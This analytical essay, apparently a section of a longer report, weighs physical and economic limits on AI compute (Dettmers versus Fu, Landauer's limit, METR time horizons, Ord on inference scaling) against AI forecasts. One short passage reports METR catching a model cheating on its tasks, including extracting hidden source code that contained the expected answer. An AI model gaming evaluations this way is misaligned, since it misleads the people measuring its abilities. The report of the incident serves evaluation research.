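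If chipmakers have overestimated demand, prices will fall and compute will be plentiful for a year or two. Growth would slow later, because chipmakers with idle factories don't build new ones. Compute around 2030 depends on factories and power plants that companies have to order in the next few years, so a loss of confidence in 2027 could limit training runs even if the technology and the electricity were available.

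## Dettmers and Fu on the physical limits of chips

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 assumes that each generation of chips will do more per watt and per dollar than the last. Tim Dettmers thinks this kind of progress is nearly over, for reasons that new factories and power plants can't change. He made his case in a December blog post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Dan Fu answered within a week in a post called "Yes, AGI Can Happen", which his employer, Together AI, summarized in *Research POV* (2025).

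Dettmers and Fu both specialize in making AI run faster on existing chips. When they appeared together on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, the episode notes listed Dettmers as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI. The notes listed Fu as an assistant professor at UC San Diego and vice president of kernels at Together AI, which sells computing power. A kernel is a low-level program that directs how a chip carries out an operation, so Fu's job depends on software being able to get more out of chips. Dettmers also has a stake, because he is building an open-source coding agent and argues that small open models threaten the largest AI companies.

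### Dettmers's argument

The post ranges widely, but the part about hardware comes down to six steps:

1. A chip has to bring data to the place where it calculates. Smaller transistors make calculation cheaper, but they do much less for the cost of moving data, which Dettmers says grows with the square of the distance.
2. Memory, not arithmetic, therefore limits what a chip can do.
3. Performance per dollar peaked around 2018. The gains since then came from features that designers can add only once, such as less precise numbers, tensor cores (circuits built for the multiplications in neural networks) and high-bandwidth memory.
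4. Linear progress needs exponential resources. Each further improvement of the same size costs several times as much as the one before.
5. Chips used to improve exponentially, which covered that cost. Now developers have to pay it themselves.
6. There are therefore "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left" before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

For the first two steps, Dettmers points to caches, the small memories on a processor that hold data it will soon need. A processor has several levels of cache made with the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are farther from the arithmetic units. He says memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Designers could easily make a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP/s, about 5,000 times the rate of Nvidia's B200, but they couldn't supply it with data.

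Dettmers applies the fourth step to ideas as well as hardware. Most new ideas in a mature field refine older ones, so each adds less. He considers the transformer close to physically optimal and expects little from attempts to improve it. But he thinks small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai could build the best model if they innovate in ways that don't depend on scale. If they can, progress would continue after scaling ends.

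Dettmers also defines AGI more broadly than most forecasters do. His version has to do everything people can, including physical work, and he thinks the data needed to train robots is too expensive to collect. That may be right, but it has no bearing on when AI will be able to do nearly all intellectual work. Nor does he doubt that AI is useful. In January 2026 he published a guide to automating one's own work with AI agents, titled *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*

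### What it costs to move a number

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list how much energy operations in modern chips typically use. Nearly all of today's processors use CMOS technology. The table converts their figures to 16-bit numbers. A femtojoule is 10^-15 joules.

| Operation | Energy in femtojoules | Relative to one calculation |
|---|---|---|
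| One calculation on 16-bit numbers | 150 | 1 |
| Moving a 16-bit number across the chip | 9,600 | 64 |
| Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory | 80,000 | 530 |

These rough figures vary with the hardware, but they support Dettmers's second step. Unless a chip uses each number hundreds of times after fetching it, most of the energy goes into moving data. The square in his first step may be too strong, at least for energy, because in the formula that Ho and colleagues use, the energy needed to charge a wire grows in proportion to its length. They also found that the electrical capacity of a wire of given length, which determines how much energy it takes to charge, hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, while transistors kept shrinking. So the energy needed to move data has grown relative to the energy needed for arithmetic, as Dettmers claims.

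Speed follows the same pattern. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Emanuele Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT, Nvidia's P100 of 2016 could perform 19 trillion operations and fetch about 730 billion bytes a second, or 26 operations per byte. They find this ratio has grown by 32.5% a year. At that rate, a chip from 2025 has to perform about 330 operations on each byte it fetches to stay busy.

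Language models often do too little computation per byte read from memory to keep a chip busy. To write one token, a model does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, and a 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes. That is one operation per byte, so a chip serving a single user would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed. Companies serve many users at once so that the chip can use each parameter hundreds of times per fetch, which is why Dettmers says that efficient use of a large model requires a large user base. This only partly solves the problem, because the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, and long conversations need a lot of memory.

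In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, lecture slides from Stanford University, Hennessy (2026) draws a related distinction. A chip waiting for one piece of data can work on another, so running many tasks in parallel hides delays. But this doesn't help when the connection to memory is already full.

Less precise numbers only partly relieve this. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data to a quarter, but Ho and colleagues expect the energy for arithmetic to fall with the square of the number of bits, to a sixteenth. Total energy use therefore falls, but memory's share of it grows.

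### How much headroom Fu's figures imply

Fu accepts that the constraints are real but thinks developers are far from reaching them. He measures this by utilization, the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a program achieves. Recent training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20%, and inference is often in the single digits. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* similarly criticizes forecasts for counting theoretical FLOP/s even though most of that capacity goes unused.

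Nobody reaches 100% utilization in practice, so a realistic target is about 40%. Epoch AI assumed that rate for 2030, and Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3.1 achieved it, judging by the run's chips, duration and total FLOP.

| Use | Utilization now | Gain from reaching 40% | Gain from reaching 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20% | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| Inference, upper end of Fu's range | 10% | 4-fold | 10-fold |
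| Inference, middle of Fu's range | 5% | 8-fold | 20-fold |

These gains are small compared with the growth that forecasters expect. If training compute has to grow fourfold a year, a twofold gain covers six months of growth and a fivefold gain covers 14. Utilization can't rise above 100%, so Fu's main source of headroom is also a one-time gain.

Low utilization is also weaker evidence against Dettmers than it looks, because it could result from the problem he describes, in which chips spend most of their time waiting for memory. Better software can recover the part lost to poor scheduling or needless data transfers. Fu has relevant experience, having worked on FlashAttention, a program that speeds up transformers by accessing main memory less often. Neither man's figures show how much of the remaining gap such software could close.

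Fu adds two other sources of headroom, one of which is training with 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but on Nvidia's B300, going from 8 to 4 bits more than triples it. If 4-bit training works well enough for the largest models, this gain and the return to 40% utilization would together increase usable computing power by a factor of four to six, enough for 12 to 16 months of growth at fourfold a year.

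Fu's other argument is that models are a "lagging indicator" because developers trained the current ones on older chips. A cluster of 100,000 B200s, each about twice as fast as an H100, has 12.5 times the computing power that Meta used for Llama 3.1, which equals almost two years of growth in training compute. Fu is right that the models of late 2025 couldn't show what such clusters would do. But forecasts of compute already include larger clusters and newer chips, so this argument is no reason to raise them. It only means that a plateau in 2025 would have been poor evidence of a limit.

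### Whether performance per dollar peaked in 2018

Dettmers's claim about 2018 is the easiest to check. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured progress in 102 Nvidia data center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They didn't estimate a separate trend for the years since 2018, so the last column shows what their long-run rates would produce over seven years.

| What a dollar buys | Yearly growth | Gain over seven years |
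|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 41% | 11-fold |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 31% | 6.7-fold |
| Memory capacity | 9% | 1.8-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 8% | 1.7-fold |

The prices are uncertain because Nvidia rarely publishes them for its best chips, and the researchers had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their per-dollar calculations. In an earlier study that covered a wider range of chips and treated tensor cores separately, Epoch AI estimated that 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew 30% a year.

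Individual chips also contradict a peak in 2018. The V100, released in 2017, cost about $10,000 and performed 10^14 FLOP/s. The H100, released in 2022, sold for $30,000 in 2023 and performs almost 10^15, or 3.3 times as much per dollar. Price-performance therefore grew 27% a year between the two releases. Both chips have tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, and both figures are for 16-bit numbers, so three of the features on Dettmers's list can't explain the difference. The move to Blackwell chips then roughly doubled price-performance.

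He also wrongly describes 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory as additions made after the peak. Nvidia introduced all three in 2016 and 2017. High-bandwidth memory was not a one-time gain, because its bandwidth in Nvidia's chips has grown 27% a year since then. However, higher prices have offset most of the benefit.

If memory limits a chip, though, bandwidth per dollar is the better measure, and it has improved so slowly that Dettmers is close to right. A buyer whose programs spend their time waiting for data would have seen a gain of about 70% in seven years. Answering one user at a time is closer to this case than training large models, which is more like running programs that reuse data well, where the gain would have been elevenfold.

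Dettmers's argument is stronger for features that designers can't add again. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing per chip between 2016 and 2024. A factor of four comes from comparing 16-bit arithmetic on the first chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the last. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a method that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doesn't suit every program. The remaining gain is about 130-fold, some of which came from tensor cores and from joining two chips into one. A number needs at least one bit, so designers can halve 4-bit numbers only twice more, and numbers that short can take very few values. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at their past rates, for much the same reasons as Dettmers.

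### Why slower chips don't give a date

Even if chips stopped improving tomorrow, scaling could continue for more than one or two years. Most of the recent growth in training compute has come from higher spending, so the exponential costs that Dettmers describes as new have been rising for years, and AI has kept improving.

At the recent pace, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about 1% of US GDP in four and a half years. If chips stopped improving, spending would have to grow fivefold a year to keep compute growing at that rate, and it would reach 1% of GDP in three and a half years. Without better chips, the growth would therefore end one year sooner. Dettmers may expect investors to give up before then, but he gives no calculation for his figure of one or two years. His most specific date is 2026 or 2027, when he expects a different source of progress to run out,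 namely improvements in how chips work together within a rack or data center.

### Landauer's limit

Physics does set a minimum energy for the kind of computing that today's chips do. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost information has to leave as heat. The minimum heat is

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

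Turning this into a limit on arithmetic requires knowing how many bits a calculation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, assumes about ten for an operation on 8-bit numbers. Two numbers go in and one comes out, so the operation erases at least eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10^13, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

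The distance to the limit depends heavily on how one counts erasures. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) considers an extreme case in which every transistor in a server processor discards a bit in every cycle. The processor would then be three orders of magnitude from the limit and, at the historical pace of one efficiency doubling every 1.57 years, would reach it in less than 18 years. Across less extreme assumptions, the paper gives a range of 15 to 60 years. Since 2000, the doubling time has been closer to 2.7 years, according to a study that Ho and colleagues cite. At that pace, it would take about 58 years to gain Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude.

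A computer could in principle avoid the limit by not erasing any information. In reversible computing, the inputs of each step can be worked out from its outputs, so no information is lost, and physicists know of no fundamental minimum for the energy such a computation needs. But reversible computing would require completely redesigning today's circuits, and nobody has built a competitive AI chip this way.

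### What conventional chips can still gain

Ordinary chips will stop improving well before they reach Landauer's limit, because transistors have to work reliably and wires have to carry signals between them. Ho and colleagues estimate where that point lies. They add up the two main costs of an operation:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²).

Q is the energy of switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch. One wire is charged for each of them. C is a wire's capacitance per unit length, L is its length and V is the voltage. The researchers estimated how far designers could improve each quantity.

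If each input is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, an operation on 4-bit numbers switches 300 transistors. Each transistor uses 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, about 60 times Landauer's minimum, for a total of 5.2 × 10^-17 joules. Wires 49 nanometers long at a quarter of a volt add 5.5 × 10^-17 joules, bringing the efficiency to about 10^16 operations per joule. When the researchers sampled from the full ranges, the typical result was about half that, 4.7 × 10^15. Converted to 16-bit numbers, this typical result is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100.

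The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation either way spanning about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Forethought also gives two orders of magnitude for conventional chips, but it takes the figure from this work, so it isn't independent support.

A 200-fold improvement would take about 22 years at the 28% annual gain that Epoch AI assumed in its forecast for 2030. It would take about 12 years at the 55% annual gain that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit arithmetic on the best chips. Conventional chips would then reach the limit between 2034 and 2044, if we count from the H100's release in 2022. The energy needed for arithmetic is therefore unlikely to stop progress by 2027.

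This doesn't fully answer Dettmers, because Ho and colleagues count mainly the wires inside the arithmetic unit and leave out most of the energy used to fetch data from memory, where he thinks the problem lies. They also exclude several technologies that might reduce that energy use, including optical connections and chips that calculate inside the memory. The 200-fold figure is too optimistic for programs that depend on memory, though it may be too pessimistic if one of those technologies works.

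An efficiency limit also puts a ceiling on price-performance, because running chips takes electricity. Today that electricity costs little compared with the chip. If chips were free and electricity stayed at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^7 joules, enough for about 10^22 FLOP on 16-bit numbers at the estimated limit. Cotra's Bio Anchors model capped price-performance at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. Reaching that cap would therefore require much cheaper electricity or something beyond conventional chips, which she did expect. A ceiling of 10^22 would matter little for her lower anchors, but it would put the median requirement of her evolution anchor out of reach this century.

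### What the brain's 20 watts show

Dettmers thinks human brains have already reached an energy limit. He says a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons almost exactly, and that cooking let humans support larger brains by increasing the energy they could get from food. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and if brains were any bigger, her gut couldn't absorb enough nutrients to keep both alive. He concludes that human intelligence can't physically increase further and that digital computers are close to the same limits.

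Even if he is right about brains, the comparison fails. He describes a limit on how much energy a body can take in, not on how much thinking can be done per joule. That limit doesn't apply to data centers. xAI's Colossus 2, for example, draws as much power as 47 million brains.

Whether silicon can match the brain's computation on 20 watts depends on how much computation the brain performs. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s implies that the brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, making it about 35 times as efficient as an H100. The ideal conventional chip that Ho and colleagues describe would perform 10^15 FLOP/s on 3.4 watts. Carlsmith's main range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. At the top of that range, the brain would be about 17 times as efficient as the ideal chip, and at the bottom it would be less efficient than an H100.

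In an older forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers, Dettmers argued that silicon packed as densely as the brain would overheat. Manufacturers already struggle to stack memory more than a few layers high. This argument is better than the one about food, because spreading a computer over a building lengthens its wires, and moving data then takes more time and energy. But it only shows that silicon will probably need more space and power than a brain, which AI companies have so far been willing to pay for.

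### The forecast against the record of 2026

In December 2025 Dettmers wrote that Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau, with no meaningful improvements to follow. A reasonable test of that is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The index did not plateau between August 2025 and September 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, the highest score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra over that period, or about 16 points a year. This is slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures since September 2024.

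The index is less useful for explaining why the models improved, because developers don't publish how much of the gain came from larger training runs, better methods or more computation per answer. If the gain came mostly from better methods, Dettmers could still be right about scaling but would be wrong that little remains to gain from better ideas.

The same data fit his rule that linear progress needs exponential resources. The index has risen by a similar amount each year while effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, which works out to roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase. Chips have contributed 1.5-fold a year to that growth. If they stopped improving but the relationship held, the index would still gain about 12 points a year for as long as spending kept growing and methods kept improving. The rule implies that progress would slow if resources grew more slowly, but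 not that it would stop.

Dettmers's claim about 2018 is wrong for arithmetic per dollar, though nearly right for memory bandwidth. His forecast of one or two more years of scaling can't be judged until the end of 2027, and rapid progress in 2026 is compatible with it. It is also too early to tell whether Blackwell was the last generation of GPUs to bring a significant improvement. The fairest test will be how much 16-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth a dollar buys on its successors, because a comparison at lower precision would include the gain from using fewer bits, which Dettmers already expects to run out.

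## How much a compute slowdown would delay AI: the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker

Dettmers's rule implies that AI would improve more slowly if compute grew more slowly, but it doesn't give the length of the delay. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025), Parker Whitfill of MIT, independent researcher Ben Snodin and Joel Becker of METR calculated a delay. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete, rather than the arrival of human-level AI. They conclude that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon will too.

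### How METR measures a time horizon

The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
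2. The AI system attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours, because it works several times faster than a person would. It may also fail at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

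The tasks are also easier than most professional work of the same length. They have clear goals that a program can check, and the people METR timed were like new hires or freelancers, with no background in the project. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A system with a one-month horizon on these tasks could therefore fall well short of human-level AI.

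*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

The compute used by AI developers grew exponentially over the same years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker connect the two trends in four steps:

1. The horizon depends on effective training compute, A × C, where C is physical training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods.
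2. Developers improve their methods by running experiments, so progress in A depends on experimental compute, E. Each improvement can make the next one harder to find.
3. The growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth rate of E. If methods improve faster than that, new ideas become too hard to find and progress slows. If they improve more slowly, experimental compute outgrows the difficulty and progress speeds up. At recent growth rates, half of any gap closes within months.
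4. C and E both grow at the same rate as total research and development compute.

Slower compute growth therefore slows both training compute and methods, in the same proportion. The result is

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute.

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. It has to be constant, because the horizon grew at a steady rate between 2019 and 2025 while compute also grew steadily. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They also cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI. Multiplying γ by 1 + r gives 0.88, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as compute. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

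These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a rate of fourfold a year gives twofold a year. Compute then takes twice as long to grow by any given factor, and a seven-month doubling time for the horizon becomes 14 months.

The second step is the most debatable. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better methods, an assumption that rules out software-only acceleration. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also tried adding human researchers as an input. In that version, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

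### The check on Llama and Qwen

The historical trends can't show that compute caused the horizon to grow, because other things, such as the number of researchers, also grew steadily. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore looked at models that differ in compute but share the same methods, such as the different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If their model is right, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family. Better methods should move the line up without changing its slope.

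They tested this with 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They inferred the horizon for most of these from benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that needs less detailed data than METR's usual procedure. They also ran Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

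The lines leveled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models got bigger. Replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have trained a model equally good at predicting text raised the R² to 0.949, though some leveling off remained.

They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two model families. Other theories with a constant γ would fit it equally well. The check also covers only the first step. It holds methods fixed, so it can't show whether experimental compute is what improves them.

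The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A seven-month doubling time means the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year. With γ at 0.45, that requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold, so better methods would account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. This is close to the threefold rate that brought the Bio Anchors dates forward, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the estimate barely narrows the dispute over that rate.

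### The delay from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker projected future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate. On this path, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows much more slowly. After 2030, they continue the growth rate of the last projected year.

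AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 if the old trend continued, and in 2033 on the slower path. At 80% reliability, the slower path would delay the one-month horizon by seven years.

The slowdown behind these dates is much more severe than a halving. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 doublings above GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. If each doubling took seven months, about two would be left at the start of 2028. The remaining doublings would take 15 months on the old trend, but in the forecast they take at least five years, so the horizon must grow at less than a quarter of its earlier rate.

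Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the doublings they require come after the slowdown begins. If the 80% horizon were a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, it would need two more doublings to reach the same length. At a quarter of the old growth rate, each doubling would take 28 months instead of seven, so the two would add three and a half years to the delay.

The delay is longer if γ falls as compute grows, as the leveling off might suggest. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a curve that allowed γ to fall, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

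The same calculation can start from a more recent horizon of 16 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes about 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if the doubling time is four months. If compute growth halves and the doubling time becomes eight months, it takes 27 months, a delay of a little over a year.

### Faster doubling in 2026

The evidence now puts the doubling time of AI's task horizon closer to four months than seven. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

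Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast horizon growth by multiplying future compute growth by the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth. If the horizon now doubles in 3.6 months instead of seven and compute growth hasn't changed, that ratio nearly doubles. Halving compute growth would then only bring the doubling time back to about seven months.

With these figures, the slowdown would come too late to affect the one-month milestone. The horizon at 50% reliability starts at 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. A one-month horizon is about two doublings from there and would arrive in spring 2027. A one-year horizon (2,000 working hours) would arrive in about May 2028, or in the middle of 2029 if growth fell to a quarter of its current rate at the start of 2028.

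But the faster doubling is also a problem for the model, in which horizon growth speeds up only when compute growth does. There is little sign that compute growth has sped up. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2023 than it did that year. Something else has probably contributed to the faster doubling, such as longer thinking at run time or AI systems that speed up research. If so, a forecaster can't simply put the higher ratio into the old formula, because a compute slowdown might not reduce the extra growth in proportion.

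### What METR can still measure

In May 2026 METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The longer tasks address this, but errors in the current horizon matter less than they seem to. If the true horizon is half the reported one, every milestone comes one doubling later, which is 3.6 months at the current rate. The effect of an error in the doubling time, however, grows with the number of doublings left before a milestone.

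*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. It suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current rate. METR's harder tasks may also have gone to more skilled people, which could have distorted the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

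Cheating is a newer difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model exploited bugs or broke the rules of the task. In one run, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

The horizon may also become a worse measure of real work as it grows. METR's November tests included tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, and the systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on OpenAI's internal research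 tasks, on which the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short record, but if Naam is right, the dates above apply to well-defined programming tasks and are too early for research as a whole.

### OpenAI's larger spending plans

The slowdown in the forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans, which the company has raised. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, wrote that the figure would reportedly rise to $750 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites a Financial Times report on a presentation from the same month that put the total for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion. Stan cautions that the $856 billion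 includes infrastructure and the February figure may not, so part of the 43% increase may come from a change in definition.

Higher total spending doesn't by itself remove the slowdown, because horizon growth depends on how fast compute grows. If OpenAI spent 43% more in every year of the plan, its compute would be 43% higher throughout but would grow no faster. At fourfold growth a year, that puts OpenAI about three months ahead of the earlier plan. Once growth has fallen to a quarter of that rate, the lead is about a year. If most of the extra money comes in 2029 and 2030 instead, compute keeps growing quickly for longer, and the forecast delays shrink much more.

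The model also includes only compute for research and development, while OpenAI's plans also cover serving customers. If serving customers uses most of the new chips, the larger budget will do little to lengthen the time horizon.

OpenAI also has to raise the money. The July presentation projects that revenue will grow 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but that OpenAI will still spend $278 billion more than it takes in over the five years. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a later report from The Information that OpenAI expects to triple its revenue to $105 billion in 2027 and burn another $40 billion in cash that year. If revenue falls short, investors would have to cover the difference or OpenAI would have to scale back the plan.

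### Ord on longer thinking

The model leaves out inference compute, which is the compute an AI system uses while working on a task. Inference compute has mattered more since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, in which the system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

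The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, separated the effect of this training from the effect of longer thinking. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the older model he assumed it was built from. He measured, in percentage points, how much better the new model did when both wrote answers of the same length, then how much it gained from writing more.

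| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the new model wrote up to 30 times as much. Developers can't easily repeat that increase, because they pay for the longer thinking every time someone uses the model. According to 80,000 Hours, developers could afford to give models a minute to think instead of none, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give them 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions.

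Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute. The estimate is based on the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

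At first, reinforcement learning used so little compute that scaling it up added little to the total. If it uses 1% as much compute as the rest of training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as the rest, as xAI appeared to have done with Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

If Ord is right, part of the horizon's recent growth came from an input that the model doesn't include. That growth could then slow even if training compute kept growing on trend, because developers can't keep multiplying thinking time. A chip shortage would slow it more than the model predicts, since the shortage would limit thinking time as well as training and experiments.

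His table covers only one pair of models from one company, and none of the benchmarks consists of the long programming tasks METR uses. 80,000 Hours doubts that the argument settles much, because AI companies have so far found something new to scale up whenever the returns to what they had been scaling diminished.

### What a longer task costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord also examined costs on METR's own tasks, dividing the cost of running a system by the hours a person would need for the same task. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour, about the same as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it failed half the time. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high and that his data cover only a few models.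 But systems with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, so he expects practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Longer tasks take more computation, just as they take people more time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this is a problem only if the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge. If a new model handles longer tasks at the same low fraction, its progress doesn't depend on unsustainable spending. Ord's hourly figures adjust for the length of the task, but many of them come from near each model's limit, where costs climb steeply, so a rise in them may only show that someone ran the model too close to its limit.

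Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the newest abilities are expensive at first but argues that they soon get cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also considers Ord's figure of 10,000 poorly supported, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and better training methods can make the slope much steeper.

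The reply expresses Ord's growing gap as a time lag. If a system can do month-long tasks but costs ten times too much, it becomes affordable after 1 to 1.4 years if costs fall at Epoch AI's rates. Costs may fall more slowly for real work, since small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. The continuation of METR's trend in 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because METR lets each system use compute until its results stop improving, whatever that costs.

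Cheaper chips account for part of the fall in cost, so a hardware ceiling would lengthen the lag. If price-performance, which has grown about 1.5-fold a year, stopped improving, costs would fall only 3.3-fold to 6.7-fold a year. The same system would then take 1.2 to 1.9 years to become affordable.

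## Whether automated research could make up for scarce compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker treat experimental compute as the only input that improves methods, so in their model slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Other forecasters think AI systems that do AI research could improve algorithms fast enough to make up for scarce hardware. In the strongest version of this idea, called software-only acceleration, AI speeds up AI research so much that progress accelerates without more hardware.

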